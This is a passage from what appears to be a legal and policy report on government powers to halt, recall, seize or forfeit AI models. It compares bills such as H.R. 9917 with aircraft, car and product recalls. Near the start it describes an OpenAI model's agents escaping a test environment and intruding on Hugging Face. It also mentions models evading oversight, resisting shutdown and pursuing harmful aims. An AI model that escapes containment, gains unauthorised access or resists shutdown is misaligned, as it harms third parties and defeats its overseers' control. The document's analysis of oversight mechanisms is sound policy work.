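The bill's requirement to offer the technology to third parties is part of its definition of a covered company, while its definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of the computing. OpenAI already sold access to other large models, so it would probably qualify as a covered company, and its unreleased model would then be covered if it had cost enough to train. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems on offer to third parties, which would exclude that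 model. A laboratory that built a powerful model and sold nothing would not be covered.

Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Officials could still have made OpenAI preserve the weights and logs, stop running the unreleased model and admit inspectors. Those steps would have helped investigators and prevented a second escape while OpenAI repaired its test environment.

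Moran had already drafted a narrower exclusion in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The version dated 23 June would make developers report attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. It exempts behaviour in a test only if an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The draft also covers serious near misses in which a third party, not the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm. It would only require reports, but adding its exclusion to H.R. 9917 would remove most of the doubt about a case like OpenAI's.

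### SB 1047 and the proposal to destroy superintelligence

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years before H.R. 9917. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which it defined as stopping the model, its training and every derivative that the developer controlled. A full shutdown would leave the weights in place. In some circumstances, companies operating large computing clusters would have needed the same ability. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would shut a model down, and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

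SB 1047 covered derivatives and computing clusters, which H.R. 9917 does not expressly mention. But according to Perez, H.R. 9917 is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher bill in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, describes a new federal agency that would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence" and the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

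The summary gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An official could plausibly apply this definition to models already on sale, because a system only has to match humans to meet it. The second is much narrower and covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Since destruction cannot be reversed, a government would want the narrower test, and would need to decide who applies it and how the developer can contest the result. The summary covers neither point. Investigators would have a copy of the model under H.R. 9917, but the summary does not require anyone to preserve one for them.

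### Powers already in force in Asia

| Law | What allows an order | What officials can order |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (in force March 2026) | A serious incident | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment of the system |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (clause from 2020) | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Emergency shutdown |
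| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force January 2026) | A breach of the Act, found by investigation | Measures to end or correct the breach |
| China, generative AI measures (in force August 2023) | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Suspension of the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (in force July 2026) | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | An end to the service |

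Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require suspension or recall whenever necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to do so. If a system was already operating when the law took effect, officials can also act on a risk of serious harm before any incident. That power lasts only for a transition period of 18 months in health care, education and finance, and 12 months elsewhere. The authorities can therefore act earlier against an old system than a new one, although new systems are likely to be more capable.

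South Korea's emergency clause requires little evidence and lets the head of any central government agency request a shutdown. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so in an emergency officials might demand a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. The newer AI act funds research into how a shutdown function could work, which suggests that the government knows about the problem.

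China's measures mainly serve to control information. Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service that does not correct its violations. The 2026 measures on chatbots that imitate human companions are closer to safety law. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. The maximum fine, for violations that harm people's lives or health, is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000). That is a small sum for a large company, so the order to stop is the more serious penalty. The order applies only to the service, and the company may keep the underlying model and use it elsewhere.

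### How often the missing element is legal authority

Perez found binding stop requirements in seven of forty governance instruments: the five Asian laws in the table, the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez counted three kinds of requirement: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the ability to halt. The Californian law qualifies only because a developer must revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labelling of AI-generated content. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws apply to a system in operation. Under the EU law, the company using the system operates the stop button, and no authority can order the company to press it.

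The proportion is low partly because of what the list includes and omits. Thirteen of the 40 entries are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one would raise the proportion from seven in 40 to seven in 28. The list also includes company policies and voluntary standards, which could not contain a binding requirement, and omits general laws that a government can use against AI, such as export controls.

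In a second study, Perez examined cases in which AI had caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything else could have stopped it. Perez resolved differences between their classifications using rules set in advance and removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

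In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 came from government agencies, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were automatic technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a literal kill switch.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 unstopped cases somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. Among the cases involving agents, technology was missing in 30 and authority in 5. The agent cases give some support to H.R. 9917's requirement that companies build the ability to stop before anyone orders them to use it. But 23 of the 30 cases where technology was missing involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about hosted language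 models.

The figure of 506 needs even more caution. Perez's rules automatically counted harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Reclassifying all of these as technical would reduce the legal share from 80% to about 41%. Perez tested a smaller change, affecting only the 78 cases where the two models disagreed and the rule decided the result, and the share fell to between 68% and 77%. Even if deepfakes are counted as a legal gap, the law usually lacks a duty to remove them, which a power to shut down the most expensive models would not create.

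The classifications are also uncertain. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five classifications. The database records only reported incidents, so a harm that someone quietly prevented is less likely to appear. Perez also did not count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. Many orders under H.R. 9917 would not count either, because the department has to find that an incident has occurred before it can act.

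### Objections to emergency shutdown powers

Officials may shut down the wrong activity or more than they need to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this did not violate the injunction, which covered only the first order. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs. An AI company that won in court could likewise face a new shutdown order the next day.

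A mistaken shutdown of an AI model is easier to reverse than the departure of an oil rig. Under H.R. 9917 the company keeps the weights and can restart within hours, and officials can choose a milder measure than a full shutdown. After an incident that has killed people, a few unnecessary days offline would be acceptable to allow time to investigate. This argument is much weaker when an order has no end date. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons and the conditions for restarting the system, and that it expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Those changes would do more to limit mistakes than the 48-hour petition, which is decided by the same secretary who issued the order.

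An administration could also use the power for political ends. The secretary of homeland security is a political appointee, the definition of loss of control is broad, and the June order applied to a company already in a public dispute with the Pentagon. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but does not expressly require the secretary to give the company the evidence. Supporters can reply that the government has already acted without such a law, and that a statute requiring an incident, a proportionate response and court review is safer than a secret letter under export law. Anthropic also asked for a statutory process. But H.R. 9917 would leave the export-control powers intact, so an administration that could not prove an incident could still send another letter.

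A shutdown can harm people who depend on the model. If a hospital uses it to help sort emergency patients, for example, shutting it down could cause deaths. When the department writes its rules, H.R. 9917 requires it to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems or earlier versions. The bill does not repeat either requirement for emergency orders, though a court might treat both as part of proportionality. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. This would help them even without a shutdown order, since models also go offline because of ordinary faults.

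Finally, an attacker could misuse the switch. If a system obeys any plausible stop command, an attacker who learned how to send one could disable it just when defenders needed it. Perez proposes authenticating each command, checking that the sender has authority to give it, and keeping both checks outside the agent's control. H.R. 9917 does not require these safeguards, although CISA could include them in the rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards that it would have to publish within 180 days.

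## Recalls, groundings and permit suspensions for aircraft, cars and consumer products

Safety regulators already take dangerous aircraft, cars and household goods out of use, as an agency would if it withdrew a dangerous AI model. These regulators act under statutes written for the purpose, and they usually have a procedure for returning the product to service. Several have also had to decide whether a company can fix a dangerous product with a software update.

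### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a directive that added a procedure to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the horizontal stabiliser on the tail moved by itself, but did not require a change to the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

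Dozens of countries grounded the aircraft while the FAA was still reaffirming its safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA grounded it too on 13 March, after wreckage and satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. In its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), the agency cited only "the possibility of a shared cause". The law required the FAA only to find an emergency that needed immediate action and then begin a proceeding to deal with it.

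The order barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers to store, repair or test the aircraft. The order had no expiry date, but the FAA promised to lift it once the emergency no longer required it. Anyone with a substantial interest could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. An airline that defied it could lose its operating certificate.

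The FAA concluded that the crashes had a common cause, software called MCAS. The software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Because MCAS relied on one sensor, a single false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing replaced the flight-control software. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2020) describes the new version, which compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ significantly. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle is too steep, and too weakly to overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. The directive also required separated wiring, a new warning and revised pilot procedures. Each aircraft had to pass a sensor test and a readiness flight before it carried passengers again.

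Because the FAA had certified the original design, it brought in a technical board that drew on experts from NASA and the Air Force and on FAA specialists who had not worked on that certification. The FAA also evaluated the pilot procedures jointly with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union. It published a draft directive in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions, including one from families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, who had fundamental concerns about MCAS. The FAA answered that the aircraft could fly and land safely even with MCAS switched off.

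The FAA lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but airlines could not fly the aircraft immediately. The FAA still had to approve each US airline's training programme and inspect every 737 MAX built since the grounding (FAA, 2021). Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions.

### What an order against a model could borrow

| Matter to settle | 737 MAX | Equivalent for an AI model |
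|---|---|---|
| Evidence for stopping | A possible shared cause of two crashes | A credible link between the incident and a particular version |
| Coverage | Two named variants, whoever operated them in US territory | The named version and specified derivatives, on every company's servers |
| Activity under way | Aircraft could reach their next planned landing | Agents doing ordinary work could reach a safe stopping point; harmful ones would stop at once |
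| Use during the ban | Flights without passengers for storage, repair and testing | Isolated runs by investigators and engineers |
| Repair | A draft directive, public comment, then a final directive | Published repair requirements, with dangerous details removed |
| Independent check | A technical board and foreign regulators | Evaluators who had no part in approving the release |
| Return | Checks on each aircraft and approval of each airline's training | Confirmation that every host runs the corrected version |

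The exception for testing matters because engineers cannot test a repair on a model they are not allowed to run. An order under H.R. 9917 to stop all inference would need a similar exception, allowing tests while the model is cut off from the internet and from customers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shut out the company's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed for the repair.

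The original grounding order did not specify the repair because nobody knew the cause in March 2019. Boeing had to wait until August 2020 for the draft directive. But the order named the agency that would decide and the legal test it would apply, and the FAA published the technical conditions as it worked them out. Perez describes the staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a structured reopening conditioned on evidence. That description seems generous, since the Commerce Department never published the evidence it required.

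An AI regulator could not take as long as the FAA did. Airlines fly an aircraft for decades and can absorb a 20-month grounding, though at great expense, whereas a leading AI model would be obsolete by then. The FAA also had detailed design standards for judging the repair. An AI regulator that had not prepared a standard in advance would have to write one during the emergency, while the developer lost customers.

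### The deepwater-drilling moratorium

The FAA grounded one design after two crashes. The Interior Department's 2010 moratorium after the Deepwater Horizon explosion was much broader. It covered drilling in more than 500 feet of water and halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued the interior secretary, Ken Salazar.

The offshore-drilling statute allowed a suspension if there was a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium as probably arbitrary. He found that the department had not justified treating all the other rigs as a threat because one had failed, and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" He also found that it had not justified setting the cutoff at 500 feet.

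The 737 MAX order would have stood up much better to this reasoning. It covered two variants with nearly identical design features, and the FAA pointed to flight data that connected the crashes.

After this defeat in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, the department issued a replacement order on 12 July that described the affected rigs by their equipment instead of water depth. It also gave fuller reasons, including the shortage of ships and equipment to contain a second spill while the first continued. The department lifted this second suspension in October. Feldman held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the companies' legal fees, but the appeals court ruled in the department's favour in 2012.

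Every copy of a model contains the same weights, so a failure in one copy is better evidence about the others than a failure on one oil rig is about other rigs. But customers add their own tools and filters, so an agency would have to consider whether those caused the incident. An order that stopped every model above a certain size because one of them had attacked a hospital would be much closer to the drilling moratorium. The agency would need to show that the other models shared the fault.

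The Administrative Procedure Act applied to the moratorium, so Hornbeck could argue that the moratorium was arbitrary. A developer facing another export-control letter could not rely on that argument, because most of the Act would not apply.

### Permits for driverless cars

California can stop a driverless car service quickly because the company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

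On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, but that update did not lead the DMV to restore the permits. The suspension had no set length, and driverless service had still not resumed in California when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

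The DMV's action against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, was narrower. In November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past police officers holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November, through conditions on its service and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The cars could still use city streets.

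The DMV had already tried restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May. It told KQED that the freeway ban would remain until Waymo showed that its fixes worked (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company still paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV had no authority (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

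A permit puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to satisfy the regulator before it may resume operating after a suspension. Permits also make partial restrictions easy. For example, an AI regulator could forbid a model to act as an agent on other people's computers but still allow ordinary chat. But American AI developers need no such permit, so an agency has to justify each interruption under whatever emergency power it has.

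The Cruise case also shows why an agency should secure the records early. The agency's engineers could not confidently judge a repair if they doubted they had the full account of what went wrong.

### When a patch is enough

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars by sending them a software update, so owners did not have to bring them in. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autosteer, which steers the car while the driver supervises. The investigation began with 11 incidents in which Teslas using the feature had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but accepted a recall to close the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The update added checks and more prominent warnings, and it could suspend Autosteer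 for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had dealt with 1,821,966 cars, about 90% of the total, by its first report in May 2024, and 2,007,492, about 99%, by the end of 2025. These figures show how widely the update spread but don't measure whether drivers paid more attention.

NHTSA soon had doubts about the update. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. One part of the update was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who had turned it on could turn it off, even while driving. The 20 crashes do not by themselves prove that the update failed, because a large fleet will have some crashes even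 with good software. NHTSA therefore also asked for the miles driven each week with and without the update, which would let it compare crash rates.

Waymo's school-bus recall raised similar doubts. Texas officials reported that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). The company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the updates (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened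 after the update (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

Sometimes a software patch is enough. NHTSA closed its investigation of a Tesla feature for moving the car remotely after Tesla improved its detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. The reported incidents had been rare and minor (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). A regulator could take the same approach to an AI model that occasionally deleted a user's files, if the developer fixed the fault and reports of it became rarer.

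The developer of a hosted model and its cloud partners can each update their services with a patch in hours. It is harder to know whether the patch works, since a fix such as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 may stop only the technique that someone reported. Evaluators would need to test the patch with attacks that the developer had not seen, and keep counting failures after the model returned to service. They could never test every possible prompt, whereas the FAA requires tests across an aircraft's whole range of possible angles to the oncoming air.

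FAA rules also require an aircraft to survive any single failure. Applying this rule to AI would mean asking what a user could do if the new classifier stopped working. The patch could be a sufficient recall if the model would only write insulting poems. But if anyone could use the model to break into hospital computer systems, the developer would need either a second safeguard that did not fail in the same circumstances or a less dangerous model.

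A filter is also a poor remedy when the model itself caused the incident by pursuing a harmful aim during ordinary work. The developer might then have to retrain the model, much as Boeing replaced the flight-control software, and the regulator would need to ensure that nobody kept running the old version. Neither a filter nor retraining would fix copies outside the developer's control.

### Seizing dangerous goods

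Two American safety statutes allow the government to seize products. One, the Consumer Product Safety Act, lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission ask a federal court to seize an "imminently hazardous" product, one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The commission can also sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer, and the court can order public warnings, repairs, refunds or a recall.

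The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the government to seize food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices that are, for example, contaminated or falsely labelled. The government sues the goods themselves, which is why cases have names such as *United States v. Ninety-Five Barrels*, a 1924 Supreme Court decision about cider vinegar. The owner can defend the goods in court. Officials can also detain food and medical devices for up to 20 days before going to court, or 30 if they need the time to bring the case.

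If the court condemns the goods, it can order them destroyed or sold, or release them to the owner under a bond, a financial guarantee that the owner will not sell them unlawfully. The owner then destroys the goods or brings them into compliance under government supervision, and pays for that supervision.

Release under bond would be a useful template for AI. A court could let a developer retrain a dangerous model or add safeguards under official supervision, and the developer would risk forfeiting a large bond if it restarted the service early. The developer would know what it had to do to resume service, and the court could still order the model destroyed if the correction failed. The weights could stay on the developer's servers, which would avoid some of the risk of a leak. But a bond could not reverse a leak, so officials would also have to control access to the weights.

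### Whether weights are a product or an article

Neither statute mentions model weights. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers an "article", or a component of one, that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use. The commission could argue that the weights are a component of a consumer chatbot. The developer would reply that consumers receive answers over a network, not the weights. The Act would be even harder to apply to Mythos 5, since only selected organisations could use it. Even for a consumer chatbot, the danger must be to people's health or lives, so a cyberattack that only cost companies money would not qualify.

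Courts have disagreed about whether intangible things count as goods. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things, not digital files sent over the internet. The files were models of teeth, sent from Pakistan to Texas for making dental aligners. In May 2025, the judge in the Character Technologies case took a broader view of "product", allowing product-liability claims over defects in the chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. Neither ruling interprets the seizure statutes, but a developer would cite *ClearCorrect*.

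Medical software is the clearest exception. The Food and Drug Administration already regulates some software as a medical device, and in 2016 Congress exempted certain kinds from the definition, which implies that other kinds can qualify. A model sold for finding tumours in scans could therefore count as a device. The definition depends on intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot would normally fall outside it even if millions of people asked it about their symptoms.

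The government could avoid the argument over whether intangible files are articles by seizing the drives that hold the weights, since drives undoubtedly are. It would then have to argue that an ordinary drive was a hazardous consumer product or a defective medical device. The drives might also belong to a cloud company and hold other customers' data. A court can seize only goods found within its district, and the same model may be running in several states and abroad. An order against the developer would be far more practical, much like the EU's recall of models, which works through the provider.

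### Goods that can be counted

Seizure and recall work well partly because officials know how many items they are looking for. Boeing had a line number for each aircraft. Tesla had an identification number for each car, so NHTSA could calculate that 23,728 Teslas still lacked the update at the end of 2025. Copies of model weights have no natural serial number, and even the developer may not know how many exist.

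A recall of cars can also succeed without reaching all of them. If Tesla's update worked, fixing 99% of the cars would remove most of the danger, because each remaining car can cause only its own crashes. But if one copy in 100 of a model's weights survives, its holder can duplicate it and, with enough hardware, use it to do as much as all the other copies did.

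## Forfeiture and copyright impoundment

The US government can seize hazardous toys and contaminated food because the goods themselves are dangerous. Civil forfeiture lets the government permanently take property linked to a crime, and prosecutors use it mostly against cash, cars and houses. Copyright law gives courts a narrower power to impound or destroy unlawful copies of a protected work. A model that has memorised song lyrics or newspaper articles may count as such a copy.

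### How civil forfeiture works

In a civil forfeiture case, such as one under the food and drug statute, the government sues the property and does not have to convict anyone. Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence and normally covers only that person's interest in the property.

Prosecutors can seek forfeiture only if a statute authorizes it for the particular offence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows forfeiture of personal property that someone used or intended to use to commit or facilitate a violation, and of anything derived from the proceeds. Other statutes cover terrorism, the proceeds of fraud, and the theft of trade secrets. The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 and a set of federal court rules govern most of the procedure.

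| Step | General rule | With model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | A judge issues a warrant on probable cause, with exceptions such as a seizure during a lawful arrest | The warrant has to identify the files, servers and companies it covers |
| Complaint | Prosecutors file a case against the property in federal court | They must decide whether the property is the drives, certain copies or the information itself |
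| Notice | The government publishes a notice and writes to anyone it knows may have a claim | Claimants could include the developer, its lenders and cloud companies |
| Claim | An owner who receives direct notice has at least 35 days to claim the property, then 21 days to answer the complaint | Customers who only buy access probably have no claim |
| Trial | The government must show that the property is more likely than not forfeitable, and that property used in a crime had a "substantial connection" to it | Usage logs would be the main evidence |
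| Innocent owner | An owner who proves innocence keeps the property | A developer that quickly shut out the criminal has a strong defence |
| Judgment | Ownership passes to the government | The developer loses the capability only if it gives up every copy |

An agency can forfeit cheaper property without going to court if nobody contests it. It must normally send notice within 60 days of the seizure, and if an owner makes a claim, prosecutors have 90 days to start a court case or return the property. But most property worth more than $500,000 has to go straight to court, as a billion-dollar model would, and the 2000 Act sets no comparable deadline for filing those cases.

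Owners can ask for their property back while the case continues if losing it would cause hardship, such as stopping a business from functioning. The agency has 15 days to respond, after which the owner can petition a court, which must normally rule within 30 days. A developer could easily show hardship, but the court may not release property on this ground if the government needs it as evidence, if its design makes it particularly suited to illegal use, or if the owner is likely to use it for more crimes. A preserved copy would meet the need for evidence, so the argument would probably be about the model's design.

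### A customer's crime and a developer's crime

If a criminal pays for access to a hosted model and uses it to break into a hospital's network, prosecutors seeking forfeiture of the model would still have to prove a substantial connection between the model and the crime. This would be much easier to prove if the model had carried out the attack than if it had explained an error message.

The developer could then use the innocent-owner defence. It would have to prove either that it did not know about the crime or that, once it knew, it did everything it reasonably could to stop the crime. The statute's examples of such steps are promptly telling the police and withdrawing the criminal's permission to use the property. A developer of a hosted model can do both within hours by reporting the account and closing it. The defence would be weaker for a company that had closed dozens of accounts over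 the same attack without changing the model.

The innocent-owner defence exists only because Congress provided it. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let the state confiscate a car in which a man had had sex with a prostitute, although his wife co-owned it and knew nothing about what he had done. The 2000 Act does not allow the defence for property that is illegal to possess, so if Congress made it a crime to possess certain weights, a developer could not use the defence for them.

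A developer that commits a crime with its own model is not an innocent owner, but the government still has to prove the crime. The hacking statute generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authority. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside a test when they broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 punishes violations with civil penalties, which do not make the model forfeitable. Forfeiture is therefore least useful when a model does something its developer never intended, which may be the kind of incident a safety regulator fears most.

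Forfeiture fits deliberate crimes better. If a company raised money by lying to investors and spent it on a training run, prosecutors could argue that the weights derived from the proceeds of fraud. The clearest case is a thief who steals weights from a developer. Federal law allows the government to forfeit stolen trade secrets and the equipment used in the theft, and the court normally orders them destroyed. The thief has no lawful business to protect, and the developer wants the same result as the government.

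Prosecutors would also have to decide how many copies were part of the crime. If the criminal's requests all went to one data centre in Virginia, the developer could argue that only that copy was used in the attack and that its copies in Oregon and Ireland were separate property. The government would answer that the weights are a single piece of information, wherever the developer stores them. No settled rule resolves this dispute. If the developer's view prevailed, the developer could forfeit the Virginia copy and restore the service from Oregon.

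### Seizure before a hearing

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally gives people a chance to be heard before the government takes their property. *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974) created a broad exception. Police found marijuana on a yacht that a company had leased to two residents of Puerto Rico. The company had known nothing about the drugs, but the authorities seized the yacht without giving it notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure because officials needed to prevent further illegal use, and an owner with advance warning could have moved, hidden or destroyed the yacht.

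In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), however, the Court required notice and a hearing before the government could seize a house, except in an emergency, because a house cannot be moved or hidden. The government had seized the house, in Hawaii, more than four years after police found drugs there. It could have protected its interest by milder means, such as an order against selling the house.

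A developer would compare its service to the house, because anyone can see whether a public chatbot is running. But the weights file is much more like the yacht, since the developer could send it abroad within minutes. A court could therefore immediately order the developer to preserve the weights and stop the dangerous use, and then hear its arguments before anyone removed its copies.

The latest of the three cases, *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), concerned the period after a seizure. Police in Alabama had seized two women's cars after finding drugs that belonged to other people. The women wanted an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars until the forfeiture trial. By six votes to three, the Court held that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary one. The standard for timeliness is flexible, and in 1983 the Court accepted an 18-month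 delay before the government filed a case over $8,850 in cash.

Unlike cash, a leading AI model loses most of its value within 18 months. A developer could cite this loss to argue for a faster trial, because courts consider how much the delay has harmed the owner. For a seized model, the statutory petition for hardship release would probably matter more than the constitutional right to a timely trial.

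### Forfeiture out of proportion to the offence

The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government sought all of it. The money was lawful, and the sentencing guidelines capped his fine at $5,000. The Court found that forfeiting the full amount would be grossly disproportionate.

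*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied the same prohibition to the states. Tyson Timbs had sold a small amount of heroin, and Indiana tried to forfeit his $42,000 Land Rover, worth about four times the maximum fine. The Supreme Court left it to the state's courts to decide whether the forfeiture was excessive, and they eventually let him keep the car.

Suppose a company deliberately uses a $5 billion model in a hacking offence that costs the victim $20 million. The maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony is normally the larger of $500,000 and twice the gain or loss, so here it would be $40 million. The model is worth 125 times that, while the cash in Bajakajian's case was about 70 times the guidelines' limit. But if the attack caused $3 billion of damage, the maximum fine would be $6 billion, more than the model's value, and the company would struggle to argue that the forfeiture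 was excessive.

The government could argue that forfeiting a model would protect the public and so would not be a fine. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Court recognised that forfeiting contraband can remove dangerous things from society, but it rejected that reasoning for a mobile home and a car-repair shop whose owner had sold cocaine. A general-purpose model is lawful to own and most customers use it harmlessly, so it resembles the shop more than the cocaine. A model trained specifically to write malicious software would be closer to contraband.

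A judge who finds a forfeiture excessive must reduce or cancel it. Reducing it is simple with cash, as when the trial judge let the government keep $15,000 of Bajakajian's money. Forfeiting 2% of a model would serve no useful purpose, so the judge would have to accept a payment instead, limit the order to certain copies, or let the developer keep the weights.

### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. *Bennis* confirmed that a valid forfeiture is not such a taking. The government may still owe compensation when officials cannot tie a model to a crime and act against it because it is dangerous.

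In the 1920s, Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars near apple orchards because the trees carried a fungus that ruined apples. The landowners in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) had done nothing wrong, but they received $100 towards removing the trees and nothing for the trees themselves. The Supreme Court upheld the order because the state could sacrifice one kind of property to save another that it considered more valuable to the public. By the same reasoning, a state could destroy a blameless developer's model without compensation to protect hospitals or the power grid, if a statute allowed it.

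In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay compensation when it physically takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. The case concerned a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up by controlling supply. If officials removed a developer's weights, made it delete its own copies and then ran the model for the government's cyber defence, the developer could rely on *Horne* to claim the model's market value. A potential claim for billions of dollars would give the government a strong reason to suspend or destroy the model rather than use it.

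In a modern example of uncompensated destruction, the federal government in 2018 reclassified bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire much faster, as illegal machine guns. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in, and courts refused to make the government pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that bump stocks were not machine guns, but many owners had already complied. If a court similarly found that the government had no legal basis for ordering a model deleted, it could not restore the model.

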